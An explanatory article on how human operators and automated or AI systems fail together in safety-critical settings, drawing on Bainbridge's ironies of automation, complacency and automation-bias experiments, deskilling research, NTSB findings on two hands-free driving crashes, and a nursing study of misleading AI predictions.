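# How operators and AI systems fail to coordinate in safety-critical control, and how to find where the breakdown occurred

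## What does it mean for an operator and an AI system to fail together?

Automatic machines now do much of the work of flying aircraft, running power stations and chemical plants, and monitoring hospital patients. People still set the machines' targets, watch them work, take their advice and step in when something goes wrong. In some accidents, neither a broken part nor an operator's blunder is enough to explain the outcome. The machine worked roughly as designed and the operator acted roughly as trained, but together they lost control of the process.

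Researchers in human factors, the study of how well people and equipment fit together, have worked on this problem since long before modern AI. Most of the older research concerns autopilots and plant controllers that follow fixed rules, while the newer work concerns systems that learn from data. Much of the older reasoning still applies because it depends on what a machine shows and does, and on how a person interprets it.

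### Control loops and their supervisors

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which something senses a process, decides, acts, and then senses the effect. For example, the water in a chemical reactor's cooling circuit should stay at a pressure of 8 bar. A gauge measures the pressure, a controller speeds up a pump if the reading is below 8 bar, and the gauge measures again. Whoever or whatever reads the gauge and adjusts the pump closes the loop. When the controller does this instead of a person, the pressure can hold all night without human action.

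In supervisory control, a machine runs the process while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, gave the term a strict and a broad definition. In the strict sense, people set initial conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then, and receive information from it, while the computer closes a loop through its own sensors and effectors (the devices it uses to act on the world). The broad sense also includes a computer that condenses data into displays, or that turns a command into detailed actions without checking their result. The difference is whether the computer can respond to new information without waiting for the supervisor. The two arrangements can look identical to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer.

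The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the experience. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case, an elevator door closes automatically, and the operator intervenes by pressing "door open" after seeing a passenger coming.

A decision aid, such as a display that lists alarms in order of urgency, alerts, ranks, predicts or recommends, and leaves the action to a person. Its wrong outputs harm the process only through something a person does or fails to do. When a system acts by itself, as an autopilot does, its errors reach the process first and a person has to catch them afterwards. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on research needs for the US military, expected the most trouble from AI that completes a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, because such systems leave people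 least aware of what is going on. It expected the least trouble from AI that helps people understand events. The boundary between aiding and acting is not sharp, however, because an aid that keeps thirty alarms off the main screen largely determines what the operator will look at.

### An invented plant

Suppose one operator runs that reactor from a control room. A brief dip in the electricity supply stops several motors, and about forty alarms arrive over the next 15 minutes. An AI aid ranks them by urgency. The top ten appear on the main screen, and the rest go into a list the operator can open.

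When the pumps restarted, a surge of pressure opened a small leak in the cooling circuit. The controller runs the pump faster, which almost makes up for the loss, so the pressure falls by only 0.05 bar a minute. After ten minutes it reaches 7.5 bar and sets off an alarm. The aid ranks that alarm 34th, and the operator is busy with the top ten. If nobody acts, the pressure will reach 6 bar half an hour after the alarm, the water will begin to boil in the hottest part of the circuit, and the reactor will lose its cooling.

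The details are fictional, but the problems are old. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against the change, so that the trend shows only when it is beyond control. She also pointed out that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators, which is a good reason to want a ranking. Slow faults also tend to be left to people. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described, extreme abnormalities triggered the main safeguards electronically, while operators had to manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

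Person and machine depend on each other at every step of this episode.

| Step | In the plant | What the step depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine senses | The gauge reads 7.5 bar | A sound gauge, and an operator who can tell if it is not |
| The machine computes | The aid scores forty alarms | A score that measures what the operator thinks it measures |
| The machine displays or acts | The screen shows ten alarms; the controller speeds up the pump | Some sign of what the screen omits and of how hard the pump is working |
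| The person notices | The operator reads the top ten | The alarm being somewhere the operator looks |
| The person interprets | The operator takes a low rank to mean "this can wait" | Knowledge of how the aid ranks |
| The person decides | The operator restarts the motors first | Enough time, and a view of the whole plant |
| The person acts | The operator sends commands through the computer | The computer taking each command in the sense the operator meant |
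| The process responds | The pressure keeps falling | Someone, or something, checking it again |

### A fault in one part, or a breakdown between two

If one detail were different, the accident would be an ordinary component fault. If the gauge had stuck at 8 bar, no alarm would have sounded, and a working gauge would have prevented the accident. If instead the pressure alarm had been at the top of the screen, and the operator had read and understood it but opened the wrong valve, the error would have been a slip, an action that does not carry out the person's intention. That failure would be on the operator's side, though a confusing row of valves may have contributed.

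Now suppose that the aid and the operator both do what their designers and trainers asked. The designers built the score to measure how fast a reading is changing, because fast changes leave the least time to respond, so a slow fall in pressure gets a low score. The operator was trained to work from the top of the list and has come to read rank as importance. The reactor would have been saved if the operator had known what the score meant and opened the list, or if the aid had scored the consequences of a fault and put the pressure alarm first.

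A coordination breakdown is a failure in how a person and a machine inform, predict or direct each other, as distinct from a fault in either alone. Almost any such breakdown can be traced back to somebody's mistake, such as one made by the designer or by whoever wrote the training. If an operator misunderstands a score the system gives, for example, one could call that a design error because somebody chose the wrong score. But the score was wrong only in relation to what operators would do with it, and it would have been fine for an operator who knew its meaning. An accident can also involve both an equipment fault, such as a worn gauge, and a misunderstanding, and telling them apart afterwards requires its own methods and records.

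A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system behaves, which they use to explain and predict its behaviour. The plant operator's mental model of the aid includes the false belief that rank means importance. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguished the operator's model from the designer's and from any model of the plant inside the computer. Each may differ from the others and from the plant itself, and Sheridan and Hennessy called reconciling them a central issue for research and design. The operator's model is especially hard to keep accurate when a machine switches between modes of behaviour.

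Situation awareness is what an operator perceives, understands and expects of the current situation. The operator here has a fair picture of the motors but almost none of the cooling circuit. The term is harmless as a description, but whether "loss of situation awareness" ever explains an accident or merely renames it is disputed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The operator in the example will have a difficult half hour even if someone points out the falling pressure. Bainbridge's paper explains why. It appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station, when managers, designers and regulators were calling for human operators to be removed as a source of error. Drawing mainly on process plants, Bainbridge argued that automation may expand the problems with the operator instead of eliminating them.

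Joint failure begins with the designer, who regards operators as unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and these can become a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they tend to be the hard ones, because the easy and predictable ones could be given to the machine.

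The operator's remaining job is mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge wrote that after a long period of watching, a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". The problem is worse because operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual but have neither.

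Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Operators come to understand a process by trying things and seeing the result, and a classroom course without practice does not replace this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, and this knowledge lasts only for the shift. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in a hurry has no time to do this and must act on minimal information.

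Operators also struggle to monitor an automated process. Studies of vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable machine too little, makes this worse. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

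Bainbridge's most serious point is that the company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. Nobody can check them in real time, so the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them. Bainbridge concluded, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." The job is also boring yet carries responsibility, a combination she counted among the worst. She knew of one plant where management had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

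Bainbridge proposed remedies but saw problems with most of them. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, but simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies. Written procedures can't cover everything either, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. She also argued that automatic systems should "fail obviously" instead of degrading gradually. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which needs an operator to intervene least often, may need the largest investment in operator training.

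The paper is five pages of reasoning from other people's studies. It reports no new experiment, and some of its evidence is mixed. One pair of researchers found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that an autopilot improved overall control in a complex cockpit simulator. The argument therefore makes it plausible that people will be at their weakest when the system needs them, but it does not establish that automation makes a system less safe on balance. Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, argued in a 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, that the problems remained unresolved despite decades of research and many accident investigations. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a similar point about the human factors profession, which tends to treat the variability of human performance as a liability to be controlled with training, procedures, design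 and automation, although few of those measures would work without that variability.

Bainbridge wrote mostly about machines that act, but much of the problem remains when a machine only advises. She thought that an operator who follows advice gets no practice in thinking, and reacts more slowly and in a less integrated way than one who works out the sequence of actions unaided. After two years of good alarm rankings from the AI system, the operator in the invented plant has hardly ever sorted forty alarms alone.

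### Teammate or tool

Bainbridge also remarked that a person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the same problems arise as in human teams that haven't clearly divided responsibility. Researchers disagree about how much further to take this comparison.

The National Academies committee defined a team by common goals, assigned roles and interdependence, and held that a team's performance is "not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances". A soldier depends on a helmet and a map, but these are not teammates, because they have no interdependent capabilities and share no understanding. Several people who report separately to one officer are not a team either. An AI system with some autonomy and a role that interlocks with other roles could be part of a team.

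The best-known critic is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who asks whether designers can build a perfect teammate or will leave users misled and disappointed. His deeper objection is about blame: a slide from one of his talks reads, "Only humans are liable, legally and morally." He prefers words such as "supertool" and "tele-bot", which keep the person visibly in control. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the debate, designing AI as a teammate tends to produce ambiguous responsibility and imitation of human sociality, while designing it as a tool tends to produce predictable results and clear responsibility. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, add that "collaboration" assumes parties of similar status, and that respect for human dignity may require a sharp line between real and faux peers.

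The committee conceded that current AI falls substantially short of what an effective teammate must do, but argued that being on a team does not imply equal authority or responsibility. Soldiers, for example, have long worked with dogs and birds. The committee held that humans should be in charge, for both practical and ethical reasons.

The two sides agree on who should answer for the outcome, and much of their disagreement is about how the word "teammate" affects people. The evidence on that is thin and mixed. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a study of designers and developers who use large language models, a researcher said that once the model feels like a collaborator "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". That supports Shneiderman, although participants also found the teammate framing productive for brainstorming.

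*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that Shneiderman might not expect. In four experiments, about 1,800 participants considered a bank's two-member lending team that had made an error, with no clear sign of which member had caused it. In most versions the error was seriously harmful, such as discrimination against applicants. Participants rated how responsible one human member was on a 100-point scale. The ratings were 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, apparently because people see an AI as less autonomous. This held even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. The experiments used imagined scenarios about loans and compared an AI partner with a human one, not an AI called "teammate" with the same AI called "tool", so they do not test Shneiderman's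 claim directly. They do suggest that people can also hold the human too responsible. If the operator in the plant worked down the list exactly as the training said, extra blame for having an AI partner would also be misplaced.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) takes a middle position, proposing that people act as "handlers" of AI systems, as soldiers do with military dogs, and keep both command and responsibility. It also calls for handlers to help with troubleshooting and repair so that they learn why things went wrong. This would improve the operator's mental model more than any choice of what to call the AI system or the operator.

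The committee's point about aggregation matters more for the study of accidents than the label does, and it holds even if one calls the aid a tool. An aid that does well in a test against past alarms and an operator who passes an examination on cooling circuits could still lose the pressure when they work together.

The label "human-AI team" makes the research harder to interpret. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 experimental studies of such teams into five main types, using features such as who leads and who depends on whom. They concluded that existing definitions give no clear way to tell a teammate from a tool. In the largest group, 18 studies, the AI is a decision aid that advises one human, who makes the final decision. Seventeen papers used commercial video games as their setting, and results from a game such as *Rocket League* are weak evidence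 about an operator dealing with dozens of alarms. Only seven papers concerned aviation, the military or space.

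## Why do operators miss the failures of a system that usually works?

Bainbridge called the human monitor's task impossible, but she argued from other people's studies. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested a version of the claim in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simple flight simulator on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Most had to keep the aircraft on target by hand, manage the fuel, and supervise an automatic routine that checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, all at the same time. When the routine missed a malfunction, the person had to catch it.

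The researchers varied how reliable the routine was. For some people, it caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either about 88% or a little over half. For others, it alternated between the high and low rates every ten minutes. People detected 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability alternated and 33% when it stayed constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. But when supervising the routine was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not its reliability varied.

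So people could see the failures, and they were willing to look for them when they had nothing else to do. Researchers call this effect automation complacency, an unfortunate name because it suggests that operators are lazy or self-satisfied, when these operators were busy. Someone who neglects the steering for two seconds sees the aircraft drift off target, but neglecting the gauges usually has no visible effect, because most of the time nothing is wrong and the automated routine often handles the problems that do occur. Each look at the gauges makes the steering slightly less accurate and seldom helps, so people gradually look less.

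Trust in a good machine can't be the whole explanation either, because some of the people with constant automation had a routine that missed almost half of the malfunctions. A machine whose performance changes every ten minutes probably keeps giving people a reason to check on it that a steadily mediocre machine doesn't.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They argued that attention is also central to automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the evidence warrants.

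### Rarer failures

Most real automation is far more reliable than this. Even at its best, the routine missed about one malfunction in eight, so people encountered its failures every few minutes. An airline pilot may go years without seeing the autopilot do anything seriously wrong. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to real conditions by making the automation fail only once in a session. Many people who had other tasks missed that failure, and they missed it more often when it came late in the session.

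Even one failure in half an hour is much more than most operators see. People are bad at spotting rare events, so a laboratory study with frequent failures probably overstates how well operators monitor. On the other hand, pilots may be more vigilant than volunteers at a personal computer, who have nothing at stake. The 33% figure is good evidence that the effect exists and can be large, but it isn't an estimate of how many failures pilots miss.

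### Out of the loop

An operator who does notice a failure still has to diagnose it and respond, and watching the system is poor preparation for that. People who have left a task to automation do it more slowly or less well when they have to take it back, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the expert system failed, the people with the poorest situation awareness were also slow to decide what to do. People who had been given more of the control beforehand lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who work out a route themselves understand the problem better than people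 who watch a program do it. This differs from complacency, because a passive operator can look at every gauge on time and still not think about what the readings mean.

An intermediate degree of automation might give most of the benefit and little of the harm. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments to examine this. It ranked systems by degree of automation, which depends on how many stages of a task the machine covers (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and how fully it covers each. As the degree rose, people and machines performed better together in routine work but worse when the automation failed, and people's situation awareness declined. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

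In the invented plant, the boundary lies between an aid that ranks alarms and one that picks which valve to open. The owners might still want the second aid. Suppose it prevents five accidents per million hours of routine work, but each time it fails there is a one in ten chance that an unprepared operator will have an accident. The plant is safer with the aid as long as it fails fewer than 50 times in a million hours. The meta-analysis shows both a benefit in routine work and a harm when the aid fails, but the numbers for a particular plant can't be taken from it, and the experiments measured task performance, not accidents.

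Operators' awareness also does not always fall as the level of automation rises. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber found that having the computer carry out the actions improved people's performance most in normal operation but hurt their recovery when the computer failed. This fits the trade-off. But when the computer chose among the options, people had higher situation awareness and a lower workload, perhaps because they had more attention left for the situation.

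### Losing the skill

A person can lose track of a situation in minutes, but skill takes longer to fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, found evidence of fading skill at four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

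This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. It also doesn't show whether the doctors lost skill or only changed their habits. A doctor used to the AI's prompts may still recognise adenomas well but search less hard for them.

Some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly intact, even among pilots who seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge had worried about both kinds of skill, and these results support her worry about thinking more than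 her worry about manual control.

### Two crashes in hands-free cars

In two fatal crashes in early 2024, the drivers' skill made no difference because neither tried to take over. Both were in Ford Mustang Mach-E cars running BlueCruise, which steers, controls speed, and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. The driver must still watch the road at all times and step in when the car does not respond to a hazard. A camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), each car struck a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

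The first crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on February 24, on Interstate 10 in San Antonio. A Honda was stopped in the centre lane, and investigators never found out why. Its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit. The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra and the Elantra driver was getting out when the Ford crashed, and both of them died.

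| Seconds before impact | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | An alert tells the driver to look at the road | |
| 26 | | An alert tells the driver to look at the road |
| 12 | The Honda comes into view on a straight, lit road | |
| 8 | A second alert sounds | |
| 5 | The driver is switching between the navigation screen and the road | The Elantra comes into view, unless another car is in the way |
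| 2 | | The sensors track a car, probably one that has just swerved around the Elantra |
| 0.4 | | The sensors register the Elantra |
| 0.2 | The driver glances at the road for the last time | The car is about to request a collision warning, too late to help |
| 0 | Impact at 74.7 mph; the limit is 70 | Impact at 72.4 mph; the limit is 45 |

Ford's monitoring system treated a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. Any look at the windshield, even for 0.2 seconds, normally restarted the count. A driver could therefore look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this for the whole journey without an alert, while watching the road only 4% of the time. The San Antonio driver did a less extreme version of this. In the last five seconds, he looked at the navigation screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road after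 each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

The system classed the Philadelphia driver as attentive too, with high confidence, because her eyes pointed at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the impact. But a photograph the camera took two seconds before the impact shows her left hand holding a dark object that looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators had another driver sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone held there, the system consistently recorded that he was looking at the windshield. The camera points at the driver's face from the steering column, so it can't detect anything that blocks the driver's view between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

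The cars were working as designed when they failed to brake. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors have previously detected it moving. At long range a sign or a bridge can look like a stopped car, and Ford did not want its cars to brake hard on a highway for no reason. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars. But it brakes only when the camera and radar together give high confidence, and when the Philadelphia car registered the Elantra, the confidence level was 0, while braking requires 5. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to brake for a stationary car at night at such speeds.

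Drivers had little chance to learn this from Ford. The company's manual describes emergency braking as working up to the car's top speed, though less well in some conditions, and does not specifically mention that the cruise control ignores stopped cars above 65 mph. In an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey that the NTSB cites, 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating partial automation as fully self-driving. Ford was relying on drivers to deal with stopped vehicles, but these two drivers behaved as if the car would do it.

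### How much does over-reliance explain?

The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. In San Antonio it attributed this to distraction, probably by the navigation system, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation. It listed two contributing factors, the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane. In Philadelphia it listed alcohol impairment first, possibly made worse by cannabis, and then distraction, probably by a phone, which it again attributed to overreliance and misuse. The contributing factors there were the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting system properly with BlueCruise.

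The evidence for over-reliance is fairly strong in the San Antonio crash. Police saw no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated, and he had driven the car almost 12,000 miles since buying it new. The road was straight, and another driver ahead of him had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda. The Ford alerted its driver twice, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. Few people would look away that long twice in half a minute while steering by hand at 75 mph, so the automation very likely made the crash more probable.

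The details leave some room for doubt, however. Each of the driver's three looks at the screen in the last five seconds was shorter than the two-second maximum that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), recommends for in-car devices. Drivers of ordinary cars look at navigation screens too. At the second alert, the Honda was almost 900 feet ahead and in plain sight. The driver must have looked up at least briefly, since the alert had stopped by the time the detailed recording began, but he didn't react. This may be partly because drivers don't expect a stopped car on a quiet highway at night. In a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), which the NTSB cites, people who saw brief views of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one.

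He also told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and he declined through his lawyer to speak to the NTSB. Investigators inferred his reliance on the car from his behaviour. Their definition of over-reliance includes not monitoring the automation properly, so saying that he over-relied on the car comes close to restating what he did. Critics raise the same problem about complacency in general.

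In Philadelphia the driver's estimated blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal standard of 0.08. She was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Elantra could have been visible for about five seconds at most, and for less if the car that swerved around it had been blocking her view. The sensor data cover only two seconds, which is too short to tell whether it was. A drunk driver looking at a phone at that speed could easily have hit the Elantra in a car with no automation.

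BlueCruise may well have made it easier for her to use the phone. The NTSB concluded that over-reliance explained at least part of her disengagement, although it had no information about how well she knew the system. Elsewhere in the report, it stated that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash, which goes beyond its evidence about her. Over-reliance is one of several plausible causes, and we can't tell from the investigation how much it contributed.

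Two crashes also can't show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall. The NTSB describes a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that compared cars that had partial automation to the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance systems, such as automatic emergency braking. The cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. That suggests partial automation is mainly a convenience, not that it causes crashes.

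### What might help

In the 1993 experiment, people monitored better when the machine's reliability varied. Engineers would not deliberately make a safety system less reliable, but it may be enough to vary who does the work. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, discussed adaptive automation, in which tasks move between person and machine as conditions change, as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, then found that temporarily returning the automated task to people improved their monitoring, whether a model set the timing in advance or the person's own performance triggered the change.

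That result is encouraging, but it comes from a laboratory, and every return to manual control is a handover that can go wrong. Drivers may also dislike having to take back the steering every ten minutes.

Manual practice is more likely to help with lost skill than with wandering attention. The pilots' results in the simulator suggest that it matters what people practise. If an airline has its crews hand-fly with all the displays working, they may be maintaining the skill that was least at risk while getting no practice at navigating without the map. For doctors, an obvious step would be to do some examinations without AI, but the Polish study doesn't show how many would be enough.

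Car designers can permanently leave some of the manual work to the driver. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems in which driver and car share the steering. These systems hold the lane less precisely, and drivers stay more engaged because they can feel the imprecision. The method works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so it can't help in BlueCruise's hands-free mode.

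The NTSB gave most thought to monitoring the driver's attention. It recommended that Ford change its system, and that NHTSA require every new car with partial automation to have one that warns drivers when short glances away from the road add up and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight. It also wanted alerts timed to minimise how long drivers look away from the road. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, already has similar requirements, including a warning after three seconds of looking away and another when shorter looks add up to ten seconds within any thirty. The ten-second count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for two full seconds.

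These rules would have brought the San Antonio driver's second alert forward by at least two seconds, to about ten seconds before the crash. The ten-second rule would probably have triggered an extra warning too, but that depends on how long he looked at the road between his long looks away. The NTSB put his total time looking away at 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but that figure includes all of a look that ended 29 seconds before impact and so fell mostly outside the period. In Philadelphia, a system that met Euro NCAP's requirement to detect a phone held high on the wheel might have made more difference, if a driver that drunk had responded to it.

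Even a good camera measures only where drivers are looking, not what they are thinking about. Drivers can also get used to alerts. In a study of everyday driving cited by the NTSB, people using a system that requires hands on the wheel got a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles on average, which suggests that many treated the warning as routine.

For the Philadelphia crash, the recommendations about speed and alcohol look more relevant than those about gaze. BlueCruise let drivers set any speed up to 80 mph in hands-free mode, regardless of the speed limit. Ford's optional speed-limiting system would have helped little, because drivers could set it to allow 20 mph over the limit, or 65 mph in that work zone. The NTSB recommended that Ford tighten these speed settings and prevent drivers from switching off emergency braking while BlueCruise is running. It asked the Department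 of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation that would cover maximum speeds and how to design systems that keep drivers engaged. It also repeated an earlier recommendation that NHTSA require alcohol detection in all new cars. Congress had set a deadline of November 2024 for a rule on impaired-driving technology, and NHTSA missed it. The remaining two recommendations concern crash reporting and recorded data.

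Better emergency braking would help whether or not the driver is paying attention. Under a federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029, emergency braking must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. A car that met the standard and was traveling at the posted 45 mph should have stopped before it reached the Elantra. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the standard requires only that the brakes come on. The NTSB calculated that if they came on 146 feet before the Honda, the impact speed would fall from 74 to about 39 mph, and the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. Drivers of such cars would see even fewer failures, and nothing in the experiments suggests they would watch more carefully as a result. On these figures, the safety gained from better braking would probably exceed whatever is lost through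 reduced attention.

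## Why do people follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

Drivers who rely too much on BlueCruise fail by doing nothing, but people who rely too much on a decision aid can fail in two ways. They make an omission error when something needs attention and they don't act because the aid gave no warning. They make a commission error when they follow wrong advice without checking it against other evidence, or despite evidence against it. Automation bias covers both errors, because people can give too much weight to the lack of a warning as well as to advice.

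*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both errors with 80 students and a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes, but said the map and gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

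In the experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, the aid improved overall performance but produced errors that people without it hardly ever made. People with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided group also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the group followed all six. They still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided group, because they did better on the 88 events the aid got right, responding correctly to 83 of them against the unaided group's 72.

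On average, these students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they did not trust it blindly. Competition for attention, the main explanation of complacency, probably accounts for many of the omission errors and perhaps some of the commission errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds, but they reported this feeling only after the session.

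Trained pilots make commission errors as well. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, though they later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If a message can change what people believe they saw, telling them to look at the other evidence may not be enough.

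### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance and under-reliance need separate rates. Over-reliance is the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of its right recommendations that they reject. A single figure, such as how often people agree with the aid, measures neither.

Suppose two operators each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an aid that is right 90 times.

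| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Agrees with the aid | Decides correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator A | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 82% | 90% |
| Operator B | 72 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 82% | 72% |

A and B agree with the aid equally often, but A has an over-reliance rate of 10%, while B follows all wrong advice. B also rejects right advice twice as often as A. If the aid is right in a share *a* of cases, and *o* and *u* are the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, then the agreement rate is *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*o*, so many pairs of *o* and *u* give the same agreement rate. Agreement also changes when engineers improve the aid, even if the operator's habits stay the same.

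The separate rates don't measure what the advice changed, because a doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the aid might have given it alone. To measure the change, researchers need either a comparison group without the aid or a record of what people thought before they saw the advice.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran one of the largest experiments that separate an aid's good advice from its bad. In their own account, AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They worked under four conditions:

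- with no AI help;
- with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention;
- with annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's record;
- with both the prediction and the annotations.

Every case included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so participants could always check the AI against them. They rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. A good judge would give high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

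Participants did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well people told the two kinds of patient apart without AI. Suppose that, without AI, they rated emergencies at 7 and other patients at 4 on average, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline would close it, and a 120% decline would leave people slightly more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

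Adding annotations to a prediction did not significantly change the results, and annotations alone had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when the data shown beside a wrong prediction did not support it.

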